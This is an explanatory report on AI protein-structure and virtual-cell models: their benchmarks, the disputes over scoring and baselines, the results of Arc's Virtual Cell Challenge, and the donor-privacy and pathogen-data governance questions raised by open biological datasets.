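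The ESM Atlas contains the results of running ESMC on 6.8 billion sequences and ESMFold2 on 1.1 billion of them. It has more than 4,000 predicted structures for each measured one in the Protein Data Bank. Biohub also broke down ESMC's internal numbers into about 16,000 features, many of which correspond to recognisable properties, such as attaching to DNA. Proteins with similar features can be related even if their sequences look very different. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) gives the example of DNA-cutting enzymes from distant branches of life that the atlas grouped together.

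ESMFold2 depends on the same archive as AlphaFold2, so it is not a separate precedent for the value of open data. Biohub's *ESMFold2*, the model's documentation, lists its training data as the Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold's database of predictions. Latent Space's *ESM*, the introduction to a podcast interview with Rives, points out that the model therefore also relies indirectly on aligned sequences.

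### How accurate Biohub's models are

Programs now predict the structures of most single proteins well, so developers compete on complexes, which are several molecules attached to one another. Tamarind Bio, which offers the models to its customers, gives Biohub's figures in *ESMFold2 and ESM-C*. ESMFold2 correctly predicted the structures of 77% of protein pairs when it had related sequences and 71% without them. It correctly predicted 55% of the structures of antibodies attached to their targets.

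*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) reports an independent comparison run at KAIST, a South Korean university. The comparison included AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 successor to AlphaFold2, and OpenDDE, a newer rival. The table shows the share of complexes that each model predicted acceptably.

| Complexes | ESMFold2 | AlphaFold 3 | OpenDDE |
|---|---|---|---|
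| 170 antibodies with their targets | 52% | 52% | 59% |
| 274 protein pairs | 76% | 74% | 74% |
| 526 proteins with a small molecule | 64% | 61% | 55% |
| 69 receptors of a type that many drugs act on | 43% | 49% | 46% |

ESMFold2 and AlphaFold 3 are about equally good on these tests. ESMFold2's lead on protein pairs is five pairs out of 274. The threshold for an acceptable antibody prediction was also fairly lenient, and only 24% of ESMFold2's predictions met the strictest threshold. Jang and colleagues raised the share of acceptable antibody predictions to between 62% and 68% by combining information from four models, so each model must have lacked some information that the others provided.

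Biohub also tested ESMFold2 in the laboratory by using it to design proteins to attach to five targets in cancer and immunology. Between 36% and 88% of the small designs attached, depending on the target, as did 15–29% of the designs derived from antibodies. Some of the designs for PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours evade the immune system, restored signalling in immune cells. This is better evidence than a benchmark score because the designs had little similarity to known proteins, so the model could not have just retrieved them. But Biohub ran the tests itself, and as Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* notes, a designed protein is still several steps away from a drug that passes clinical trials.

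An outside test suggests that choosing good designs remains hard. *Revisiting Structure-Based Filtering for AI-Designed Antibodies* (2026) examined how well the models' confidence scores separate antibody designs that work from those that fail. At a cut-off that let through 10% of the failures, one of ESMFold2's scores kept 38% of the working designs and the equivalent score from AlphaFold 3 kept 34%, so a laboratory using either would discard most of its working designs.

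Several scientists assessed the release for a *Nature* news story, which Scientific American reprinted as *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*. Gemma Atkinson of Lund University called the atlas an "extraordinary resource". Sergey Ovchinnikov of MIT found the predictions impressive but not very surprising, and said Biohub had not compared ESMFold2 directly with some strong open models. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University wanted to know how well ESMFold2 handles proteins unlike any already known. His team had found that the first ESMFold was not especially good at unusual proteins, particularly those from environmental samples. His question matters for the atlas because most of its entries come from such samples and few have a measured structure to check against.

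### Why cells are a harder problem

Bouatta and colleagues list three properties that made protein structure suitable for machine learning: a huge number of possible answers, a clear way to score a prediction, and plenty of data. They describe such a clear score as unusual in biology. Cells also offer a huge number of possible answers, but the other two properties are mostly missing.

A typical protein has one fairly stable shape, which is much the same in a liver cell and a kidney cell. Some proteins, however, switch between shapes, and others have no fixed shape. Bouatta and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold2 predicts the shape a protein takes under the conditions in which it would crystallize. Even so, a structure measured in 1976 can still help train a model today.

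A cell's response is much less stable. As with HNF4A, it varies with cell type and the time since the perturbation. It can also depend on neighbouring cells and on recent events such as an infection. Two laboratories could therefore apply the same perturbation and correctly measure different responses.

Protein models already do worse when a protein's surroundings matter more. AlphaFold2 was much less accurate on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other proteins. In the KAIST tests, AlphaFold 3 predicted 74% of protein pairs acceptably, but only 52% of antibody-target pairs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that biological function generally depends on how molecules interact, rather than on the shape of one molecule alone. In a cell, thousands of kinds of protein interact at once.

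Evolution also supplied protein researchers with an enormous amount of free data. Mutations that ruined a protein mostly died out, so the surviving sequences mostly record changes that worked or at least did little harm. Evolution left no comparable record of how cells respond. The closest equivalent is the hundreds of millions of readings from resting cells. A model can learn from those by predicting hidden gene counts, much as ESMC predicts hidden amino acids, but the patterns are less useful because resting cells don't show which gene controls which. Protein researchers don't have this problem, since it doesn't matter which amino acid changed first when two change together because they touch.

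RNA, an intermediate case between proteins and cells, may show how far the approach extends. Like proteins, RNA molecules fold, and scientists have plenty of their sequences, but they have measured orders of magnitude fewer structures for RNA than for proteins. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* calls it an open question whether the success of protein language models extends to RNA. If researchers are still unsure about another folding molecule, they have even less reason to be confident about whole cells.

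Researchers also have no agreed way to score a prediction about a cell. A model can do well on average error by predicting no change, and other scores rank models differently. CASP had been running for 26 years when AlphaFold2 won, while contests for cell models are very new.

### What supporters think carries over

Supporters of the initiative can cite the Protein Data Bank as a precedent for cooperation without claiming that cells resemble proteins. Biohub said in April that the data bank succeeded because researchers around the world organised it and contributed to it. Months earlier, in *Launching the first large-scale scientific initiative combining frontier AI with frontier biology*, Biohub had acknowledged that understanding cells "cannot be solved by computation alone" and would require new ways of generating data. On this view, the lack of free data from evolution is a reason to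 pay for experiments.

Mahajan and Trefethen, explaining the OpenAI Foundation's grants, credit the Protein Data Bank and CASP together for AlphaFold2. The foundation is therefore funding blinded competitions for drug data as well as the data themselves. This seems to be the strongest version of the argument, because data and competitions could both help even if cells require an entirely different kind of model.

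The protein precedent also shows that measuring a tiny share of the possibilities can be enough. AlphaFold2 had about one measured protein for every 22,000 sequences in its largest database. Biohub's 2025 plan allowed for about 2.5 million experiments. If laboratories used all of them to test pairs of genes in 400 cell types, they would cover about one combination in 32,000, a similar proportion.

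Structure prediction worked for proteins because evolution reuses the same basic shapes, and the archive had examples of enough of them. Cells may reuse responses in a similar way. Many genes act through the same transcription factors, so disabling any of several genes could produce much the same effect. 2.5 million experiments could cover the patterns of response well if there are only a few thousand distinct ones, but not if most cell types respond in their own way. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and finding out may be one of the most useful results of the initiative's first datasets.

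The Protein Data Bank also releases data less promptly than its reputation for openness suggests. According to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*, scientists asked the archive to hold 85.6% of the structures they deposited in 2025 until publication. The delay gives the scientists who did the work a head start, unlike Biohub's embargo, which favors companies that paid for it. It also helps make CASP possible, because the contest needs structures that have been solved but are not yet public.

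Biohub could use a delay in the same way by withholding some results from everyone, including its funders and its own model builders, until developers have submitted their predictions. The data under commercial embargo would be unsuitable because Google DeepMind and the other companies, all likely competitors, would already have seen the answers. Finding enough test cases should be easier than for proteins. CASP has obtained 1,300 targets over sixteen rounds, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services*, and good ones are getting harder to find as the contest concentrates on problems that AI has not yet solved. The T-cell study from the Billion Cells Project switched off 12,748 genes, so a contest could hide the results for several hundred of them and still leave more than 12,000 for training.

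## Tests of models that predict how cells respond

Researchers test a virtual cell model on experiments left out of its training data. Recent studies disagree about whether the leading models pass such tests, and much of the disagreement is about how to score the tests.

### How a test works

Researchers average the predicted cells for each hidden perturbation into one profile, average the measured cells into another, and compare the two, as *AI Scientists for Building Virtual-Cell Models* (2025) describes. They then average the scores over all the hidden perturbations. They compare averages because sequencing destroys each cell, so they cannot check a prediction cell by cell.

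Researchers can compare the profiles by calculating the squared error over all genes, the correlation between the predicted and measured changes, or the overlap between the genes predicted to change most and those that did. None of these numbers means much alone, so researchers also score a baseline, a simple prediction that a complex model must beat to show that it has learned something useful. One baseline predicts no change. Another predicts the average response to all the perturbations in the training data, whichever gene the researchers disabled.

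The average response is surprisingly hard to beat because responses to different perturbations have a lot in common. Cells that lose an important gene often slow their growth and switch on the same stress genes. The table shows invented changes in RNA counts after a laboratory switches off HNF4A in kidney cells, alongside predictions from the average baseline and from a model that attempts a more specific prediction.

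| Gene | Measured change | Average baseline | Specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress gene A | +11 | +10 | +5 |
| Stress gene B | +7 | +8 | +12 |
| Growth gene | −6 | −6 | −2 |
| Actin | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Kidney transporter | −9 | 0 | −8 |

The baseline's mean squared error is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 81)/5 = 16.6, lower than the specific model's 17.4. The baseline also has the higher correlation with the measured changes, 0.88 against 0.85. It scores better on both measures even though it misses the transporter, the one response that distinguishes HNF4A from other genes. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) calls this failure "mean collapse".

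One remedy is to subtract the average response from both the measured and predicted changes before scoring. The measured changes become +1, −1, 0, 0 and −9, and the specific model's predictions correlate with them at 0.64. The baseline's predictions all become zero, so it gets no credit.

Another remedy is to check whether the prediction for HNF4A looks more like the measured response to HNF4A than like the responses to other genes. *PRiMeFlow* (2026) gives the formula for one such measure, the Perturbation Discrimination Score:

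score = 1 − (rank − 1)/N

Here N is the number of perturbations, and the rank is 1 if the correct response is the closest to the prediction. If it is the 31st closest out of 300, the score is 0.9. A model that predicts the same response for every gene averages about 0.5.

### The 2025 baseline study

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, *Nature Methods*, 2025) is the best-known test of these models. The researchers compared seven deep-learning models, which are neural networks with many layers. Five of them, scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE, are foundation models, which developers train on a very large general dataset and then adapt to particular tasks. The other two are GEARS and CPA. Because scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed to predict the effects of perturbations,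 the researchers added a simple final step that turned these models' output into predicted gene activity.

One test used pairs of genes. An earlier experiment had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs in K562, a leukaemia cell line. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this with five random splits. Their main baseline added up the effects of the two genes:

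prediction for A and B together = reading with A + reading with B − untreated reading

If a gene's reading (on a logarithmic scale) is 5 in untreated cells, 7 with A and 4 with B, the baseline adds the two changes, +2 and −1, and predicts 6 for A and B together. The baseline uses no data on pairs, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors than it did across the 1,000 most active genes.

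An additive baseline can never predict an interaction, in which the combined effect of two genes differs from the sum of their separate effects. A complex model should be useful here. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 readings, but no model identified them better than the baseline that predicts no change. The models mostly predicted that the combined effect would be weaker than the sum. They rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and correct predictions of this kind were even rarer.

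Another test asked for the effects of single genes that were absent from the training data, using three datasets from K562 and RPE1, a line derived from the retina. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues left out CPA, which cannot do this task, and scFoundation, because the datasets lacked most of the genes it needed. The baselines were the average response and a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y is the table of readings, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation. G holds ten numbers for each measured gene that summarise how its activity tends to vary, and P holds ten numbers for each disabled gene. W determines how strongly each combination of these numbers affects the reading, and b holds each gene's average reading. Fitting W takes a single calculation. None of the deep-learning models consistently beat either baseline.

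The linear model was consistently more accurate than all the others in this test when Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues took P from perturbation experiments in the other cell line. Training on atlases of resting cells gave only a small benefit over random numbers. These results support Biohub's decision to pay for perturbation experiments and are a reason to expect less from NIH's collections, which mostly describe cells at rest.

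The study covered four datasets from only two cell lines, and it kept perturbations that might not have worked. But to treat the models fairly, the researchers asked the original developers to review their code. When CPA's developers sent a correction that made CPA perform worse, the researchers reported the earlier, better result. Other groups reached similar conclusions. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a study from Pfizer, found that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep-learning models. *Systema*, which covered ten datasets, found that simple averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT.

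### Whether the scores were at fault

*Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) blamed the scoring. It argued that scores based on unweighted errors, or on changes measured against untreated cells, reward a model for predicting the average, for the reason given in the table above. It proposed giving more weight to the genes that responded most to each perturbation.

*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, a preprint from October 2025, extended the argument to 14 datasets and 13 scores. It checked each score with a positive control, a prediction that should score very well. Palla explains in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* that such a control essentially resamples real cells with the same perturbation. If the average response gets 0.88 and real data gets 0.90, a good model has only 0.02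 of room to improve on the average, so the score is of little use. Squared error and the ordinary correlation often failed this check. On scores that passed it, deep-learning models beat the average, no-change and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive baseline too.

This reply makes it unlikely that the models learned nothing. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had tried several scores, including a correlation of changes, but the preprint found that correlation, among other scores, unreliable. The replacement scores also have a drawback. In slides from a November 2025 workshop, Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber (2025) point out that a score based on the genes that changed most has no negative examples. A model could falsely predict changes in hundreds of other genes without lowering its score. Those false predictions would matter to a biologist who had to follow them up in the laboratory.

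### What the 2026 benchmarks found

Work from 2026 confirms the baseline study on some tasks but overturns it on others. Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence for complex models in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*. They tested more than 600 models. For most, they represented each gene as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicted a hidden gene's effect from the known effects of genes with similar embeddings. They also saw no clear benefit on the 105 single genes in the gene-pair dataset that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had used. But some embeddings did much better than the baselines on a larger dataset, with about 2,000 genes disabled in each of four cell lines.

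The best embeddings came from existing knowledge about genes, especially networks of protein interactions. Embeddings that models learned from single-cell data did worse. When Cole and colleagues combined all the sources, the predictions for two cell lines were as accurate as the estimated experimental error allowed. For the other two, the combination closed 86% and 53% of the gap. GenBio AI, the company behind the study, builds foundation models and benefits from a finding that they work, but its own models were not the best single source.

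Those tests concerned new genes in familiar cell lines. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tested six prediction models and three baselines on new cell lines and new donors. When the test cell lines differed more from the training lines, the overlap between the 50 genes predicted to change most and the 50 that did was 21% lower, but the correlation was only 3% lower. In the donor test, all nine models had correlations above 0.9 but the overlap was only about 0.35, so a developer who reported only the correlation could make a poor model look excellent.

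The effects of drugs seem harder to predict than the effects of disabling genes. In tests on new drugs, two of the models that Mao and colleagues evaluated correctly predicted the direction of about 81% of the changes, but the changes they predicted were less than 30% as large as the measured ones. Cole and colleagues found that no embedding convincingly beat the simple baselines at predicting the size of drug responses in Tahoe-100M, although some helped predict which genes would respond. They suggest that a drug may act on several proteins at once, and that researchers know less about the interactions involved.

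Simple methods have also improved. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, from July 2026, reports that its method did as well as or better than deep models on four datasets when carrying a known response over to a new group of cells. But filtered datasets can make simple methods look better than they are. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen used a majority vote to predict whether each gene would respond. The predictions were right 62–80% of the time on datasets filtered for benchmarking, and accuracy collapsed on the full data.

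Together, these studies suggest that complex models can now beat simple baselines for new genes in well-studied cell lines, mainly by drawing on outside knowledge. There is no comparable evidence yet for unfamiliar cell types or new drugs.

### State and Biohub's own models

Unlike most of the models above, the Arc Institute's State uses the known effects of perturbations in some cell lines to predict their effects in new ones. The evidence that it does this better than every published method is mixed, although Nexithon Technologies considers the question "settled". Cole and colleagues compared State with a fairly small neural network on two datasets. The network matched or beat State on three of six combinations of dataset and score, by up to 64%, and did worse on the other three. Replacing the network's information about each gene with a plain label made little difference, so the network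 was probably just carrying over the responses it had seen in other cell lines. Arc has since released Stack, which predicts the response of a new cell type from examples the user supplies with the question.

Biohub's *GEN highlights CZI’s virtual cell efforts as industry competitions emerge* names two cell models that Biohub has built, scGenePT for single-cell perturbations and TranscriptFormer for predictions across species. In the tests by Cole and colleagues, TranscriptFormer's gene embeddings ranked below random ones and above only the no-change baseline. TranscriptFormer wasn't built for this task, but the result suggests that Biohub will need a rather different model, as well as more data, to predict responses to perturbations.

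### The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge

When model developers create their own benchmarks, readers can always suspect that they chose a test they could win. The Arc Institute therefore started the Virtual Cell Challenge, an annual contest that uses hidden data and is modeled on the protein contest CASP. For the 2025 round, it measured about 300,000 embryonic stem cells, about 1,000 for each of 300 genes whose activity it had lowered. Teams received some of the results for training and had to predict the rest. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, more than 1,200 teams submitted results and over 300 made final entries.

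Arc combined three scores: the discrimination score described earlier, the overlap between the predicted and measured lists of responding genes, and the average absolute error over all genes. Almost every model had a larger error than a prediction of the average response. Arc did not penalise entries for this, so competitors could ignore the error and concentrate on the other two scores.

Some of them found that they could raise the discrimination score by multiplying all their predictions by a large number. The score measured distance by adding up the absolute differences between predicted and measured changes. If p is the predicted change in a gene, t the measured change and c a large multiplier, then

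Σ |c·p − t| = c × Σ |p| − Σ sign(p) × t

The first part is the same for every measured response in the comparison, so the ranking depends only on the second part, which rewards getting the directions right. Without the multiplier, a prediction close to zero for every gene is also close to the weakest measured response, even if that response came from the wrong perturbation. Since models tend to underestimate changes, the multiplier could help a lot without adding any biological information.

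gmdbioinformatics (2025), in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, a newsletter, reported that such transformations multiplied teams' scores, and that transformed random data sometimes outscored the best models. LaPierre, in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, notes that one of the leading entries was openly called "Leaderboard Hacker". Arc replied that this behaviour of the score was not exactly a bug, and that teams still had to identify the right genes to finish near the top. Even so, it added a separate Generalist Prize, based on seven scores, instead of changing the rules during the contest.

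BioMap Research won the main prize of $100,000. Its team combined a foundation model with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data, because a purely AI-based approach "did not consistently outperform statistical baselines". The third-place team used a statistical method that averaged other cell lines' responses, weighted by similarity, then scaled the predictions to suit the discrimination score. Altos Labs won the Generalist Prize with a neural network trained on about 7 million cells. A regression model from the company Turbine came third in that ranking.

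### The 2026 round

The second round was closer to what Biohub wants to do. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams had to predict responses in cell lines for which they had only untreated cells and a list of disabled genes. Arc measured six lines, using three for a public leaderboard and three for the final test. It combined six scores so that teams would gain less by gaming any one of them.

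Illumina (2026) announced on 19 November that its laboratory had won with the help of its Billion Cell Atlas. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives the results for the leading teams:

| Place | Team | Score | Main resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Illumina | 0.4399 | Its own atlas of perturbed cells, and statistical weighting of earlier experiments |
| 2 | FlowState, two independent researchers | 0.3348 | 222 public datasets from 128 studies |
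| 3 | Xaira Therapeutics | 0.3263 | X-Cell, a foundation model trained on over 37 million cells, and earlier experiments |

Only 0.0198 separated second place from seventh, so the order of those teams means little. Illumina's lead over FlowState was five times as large. None of the top five teams relied on a foundation model alone. They started with real measurements of the same perturbation in other cells and adjusted them to the new cell line. They could do this because public data from one cell line already covered 277 of the 300 disabled genes, and data from two others covered 298.

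The models did not adjust their predictions very well to different cell lines. Arc examined ten leading models from the leaderboard stage and found that their predictions for the same gene in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89. The laboratory measurements had a similarity of only 0.55. The models had learned what cells have in common but missed much of what makes each kind different, which matters when predicting, for example, a kidney cell's response from a liver cell's. David Burke of Arc said at the award event that current models add little to the measurements from another cell line.

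They also predicted too many effects. Disabling a gene typically changed 22 to 44 other genes significantly, but Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500. Even if those 500 included all the right ones, more than 90% would be false positives. *PRiMeFlow* explains that the 2025 overlap score cut each predicted list to the length of the true one, and that score would therefore have ignored most of this error. Accuracy also dropped markedly on a brain tumour cell line in which perturbations had unusually broad effects.

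### Whether more data helps

Illumina's victory is probably the best argument for Biohub's plan. Illumina had by far the largest collection of perturbation data, from more than 200 cell lines, and won by a wide margin. Eyal Ben David, who leads its atlas, credited the depth, diversity and quality of the data as well as the algorithm. But the entries differed in both data and method, so it is unclear from the result which mattered more. Training FlowState's model on Illumina's data, or Illumina's model on the public data, would help settle this.

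The number of cells alone is a poor predictor of success. FlowState finished slightly ahead of Xaira using public data that took a lot of work to standardise. Tahoe-100M is huge but covers few drugs, and in tests by Cole and colleagues it was not enough to predict the size of responses to new drugs. Their models did best on a dataset that has under a million cells but covers about 2,000 genes in each cell line. Predicting responses to genetic perturbations is easier, so these results do not isolate the effect of diversity, but they fit with recent projects that run more experiments with fewer cells in each.

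More data can also make a model worse. Mao and colleagues trained models to predict a large K562 experiment from smaller ones in the same cell line. Adding one dataset improved all six of their scores on average, but adding another from the same original study worsened all six. Using each laboratory's untreated cells to adjust for batch effects raised the share of changes predicted in the right direction from 57.4% to between 61.4% and 63%, a modest gain that required no new measurements. Turbine's *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026) also reports that correcting a bias related to the number of cells improved models.

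Plateaus are harder to interpret. The combined model of Cole and colleagues reached the experimental limit in two cell lines, so more data of the same kind could not improve its score there. This is a limit of the test, and a harder test might show that the model could still improve a lot. In the same study, combining embeddings did not improve predictions for drugs, perhaps because there were too few different drugs to learn from. Larger models have helped somewhat. Among GenBio AI's cell models, the version with 100 million parameters had better embeddings than the one with 3 million.

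These comparisons do not establish a scaling curve, which would show how fast the error falls as varied data grow. If each doubling of the data removed 10% of the remaining error above the experimental limit, going from 500 million cells to 8 billion (four doublings) would remove about 34% of that error. Going to a trillion (11 doublings) would remove about 69%. If each doubling removed 25%, 8 billion cells would achieve roughly what a trillion would at the slower rate. Biohub can probably afford billions of cells but not a trillion, so its plan depends on the error falling at closer to the faster rate or on choosing experiments much better than at random.

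### Accurate models within five years

Rives told Reuters, in a report published by KSL, that he expects accurate predictive models within five years, by about October 2031. The report gives no threshold for "accurate", and researchers who disagree about what limits the models would expect different results.

If scale is the main constraint, the target is realistic, and models should improve noticeably after Biohub releases its first dataset. The Arc contests of 2028 and 2029 would be a good place to check. If entries trained on several times more varied data still predicted nearly the same response for different cell lines, scale would look much less likely to be the main constraint.

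Others think the measurements are the problem. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* calls RNA "only a fingerprint" of a cell's internal state and argues for testing models on practical tasks. Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber suggest predicting how fast cells multiply, how strongly they contract or whether immune cells become exhausted, using data that track cells through space and time. If they are right, Rives could meet his target for RNA counts and still disappoint drug developers. Biohub's new microscopes might supply the missing data, but by 2031 Biohub would have to finish the microscopes, build large datasets and train models on them.

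Models may also need better information about cause and effect inside the cell. Cole and colleagues found protein interaction networks more useful than embeddings learned from gene activity, and they suggest that data on interactions in different cell types might be more useful than further single-cell readings. Existing networks mostly combine evidence from many cell types, so they predict shared responses better than responses specific to one type, such as kidney cells. If this is right, a programme that bought mainly RNA counts would make progress at first and then stall on the differences between cell types that the 2026 entries missed. Some of the money for measuring proteins would then be better spent on finding out which proteins interact in each cell type.

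The case for better tests leads to a different prediction, that someone will report an accurate model by 2031 whether or not it is useful, because developers can choose from many scores and usually find a favourable one. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, finds that "the jury is still out" on foundation models and advises choosing scores to suit the intended use. Biohub could set a demanding standard now. For example, it could test models on hidden data from primary cells and require their predictions to be more accurate than the best available measurement from another cell type and nearly as accurate as a repeat of the experiment.

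By that standard, accurate predictions for single disabled genes in common cell lines seem likely well before 2031, since some models are already near the experimental limit. AI systems are also starting to design these models, which could speed up the work. Accurate predictions for unfamiliar primary cells have perhaps an even chance, and depend on Biohub measuring many more kinds of cell. General predictions for new drugs and combinations of genes look unlikely within five years, because the models are weakest there and they require the most experiments.

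## Privacy and misuse risks of open biological data

Better virtual cell models will probably need many more cells taken directly from people, so some of the most useful data will also be the most private. Researchers can't recall an open dataset once others have copied it, so they have to decide before release whether it could expose a donor and whether someone could use a model trained on it to cause harm. The risk of misuse comes mainly from data on viruses and other pathogens, and requires different rules from those that protect donors.

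### How cell data can identify a donor

Two unrelated people differ at millions of places in their DNA, and a few dozen of these are enough to tell one person from everyone else. Suppose a position has two equally common versions. Each person inherits two copies, so a quarter of people have only the first version, half have one of each, and a quarter have only the second. The chance that two strangers match at that position is

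0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25² = 0.375

The chance that they match at 30 independent positions is 0.375³⁰, or about 1 in 6 trillion.

An anonymous DNA sequence can still be traced to a person through relatives. In 2018 California police identified the Golden State Killer by uploading DNA from an old crime scene to a genealogy website, finding distant cousins and building a family tree. Yaniv Erlich and colleagues calculated that year that a genealogy database covering 2% of a population could be used to find a third cousin or closer relative of almost anyone in that population. Donating tissue can therefore also expose siblings, children and cousins who never agreed to take part.

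RNA carries much of the same information as DNA because cells copy it from DNA letter by letter. Raw RNA sequencing reads therefore contain the donor's variants in every active gene. Publishing only each gene's RNA count hides the letters, but many inherited variants raise or lower the activity of a nearby gene, so the counts still provide clues to which variants the donor has. Someone who already had a person's DNA profile could use these clues to check whether that person was in the dataset. If each gene's count doubled the odds of a correct match, 33 independent genes would multiply them by 2³³, or about 8.6 billion. Real counts are noisy, and most genes reveal less. Even so, Gamze Gürsoy's group at Columbia University showed in *Cell* in 2024 that it could link donors in single-cell count tables to their DNA profiles.

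A match may reveal a diagnosis, since many datasets include only people with a particular disease. American federal law stops health insurers and most employers from using genetic information against people, but it does not cover life insurance. Most known re-identifications of research donors were demonstrations by academics, so the harm is still largely potential. The risk could grow as more people join genealogy databases, because donors cannot change their DNA.

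### Consent, de-identification and controlled access

The usual protection is de-identification, in which a hospital or laboratory replaces the donor's name with a code and removes details such as addresses and exact dates. American health privacy rules list 18 kinds of identifier to remove but do not name DNA sequences. The details that remain can also help identify the donor. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 affects about 50 people in a city of 5 million. Knowing the donor's sex cuts this to about 25, and knowing their age to within five years may leave two or three.

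Consent forms describe what researchers will do with donors' tissue, who may receive the data and whether companies may profit from them. Many forms ask for broad consent, which covers unspecified future studies. American rules also generally let researchers study leftover tissue without consent if they cannot readily identify the donor. A person who gave a kidney sample in 2010 may therefore never have considered that an AI company could train a model on data from it. Donors can usually withdraw consent for further use, but this cannot retrieve copies of the data that others have already downloaded.

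Archives put more sensitive data under controlled access, which requires scientists to apply, describe their project and promise not to try to identify anyone. At NIH, committees of agency staff review requests for human genetic data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that these committees can take months, that scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. Applying for data from 20 studies could delay a model developer by a year.

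Trusted research environments let approved scientists analyse data without receiving a copy. The scientists submit code, a secure computer runs it, and staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY handles English health records this way. Training a large AI model inside such a system is harder, because it needs far more computing and the model may have memorised some of the data. In 2025 NIH told approved users of its controlled genetic data not to share generative AI models trained on that data. If that instruction still applies, Biohub could not openly release a generative model trained on it.

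### Patient tissue and cell lines

Tissue from patients raises the most privacy concern. This includes tumour slices for spatial transcriptomics, the organs in Tabula Sapiens and HuBMAP, and much of CELLxGENE. Blood cells from a few volunteers, as in the Billion Cells Project's T-cell study, carry the same kind of genetic information, but the volunteers may be healthy, so identifying them would reveal less.

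Standard cell lines, including all those in Tahoe-100M, raise much less concern. Laboratories have shared the leukaemia line K562 for about half a century, and its DNA sequence is already public. But a donor's family can still have an interest in an old line. Doctors took the cells for the HeLa line from Henrietta Lacks in 1951 without her consent. In 2013 scientists published the HeLa genome without asking her family, and NIH then agreed to control access to the sequence and give her relatives a say in who could use it. Stem cell lines from recent donors need similar care.

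Biohub could release both raw reads and counts for standard cell lines. For patient tissue, it would be safer to keep the raw reads under controlled access and publish the counts openly after checking how much they reveal about donors. Mouse and zebrafish data raise no donor privacy issue, and most microscope images of cells reveal little about a person's DNA.

### Why pathogen data cause more concern

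A model of human cells might predict that switching off HNF4A lowers the activity of a kidney transporter gene. Someone could conceivably misuse knowledge of how cells fail, but this prediction is mainly useful for medicine and describes nothing that could spread from person to person. A model that predicted how changes to a virus affect its spread would be more dangerous, because a virus made using those predictions could start a pandemic if it were released by accident or in an attack.

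Pathogen sequences alone should be less useful for misuse than sequences linked to measured properties. Bloomfield and colleagues reason that cells and organisms are too complex to reliably predict a virus's behaviour from its genome, so laboratory measurements of that behaviour give a model information it would otherwise lack. These measurements are also expensive and require expertise, so there are fewer producers to oversee than people who can download a model.

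The argument is plausible but still needs testing. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict aspects of viral fitness from sequences alone, and say they would have to revise their scheme if models can learn enough from such data. However, *AIxBio horizon scan spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, found that biological models still generalise poorly, especially when predicting the effects of viral mutations.

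Data on human cells and data on pathogens can overlap. For example, if a laboratory infected cells with different viruses and recorded the responses, the results could link each virus to its properties. Biohub has not said that the initiative will run such experiments. Biohub could require a separate review of any it funds, without delaying work on disabled genes or ordinary drugs.

### The proposal to classify pathogen data

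In February 2026 *Science* published Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a call for governments to restrict a narrow class of biological data. The longer version by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues divides data into five levels:

| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi | Managed access, with a record of use |
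| 2 | Properties of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | Properties of viruses likely to infect people | Approval for each use, in a secure system |
| 4 | Variants more dangerous than known natural viruses | Screening of users and the closest monitoring |

Nearly everything Biohub has described would fall into level 0. The rules would cover only newly created data, so the virus sequences already in NIH's public archives would stay there.

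Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. An independent body would hear appeals, which NIH's genetic data committees do not offer. The rules would also apply to privately funded research, unlike several American biosafety policies that bind only institutions that accept government money. Biohub and the companies are supplying $800 million of private funding.

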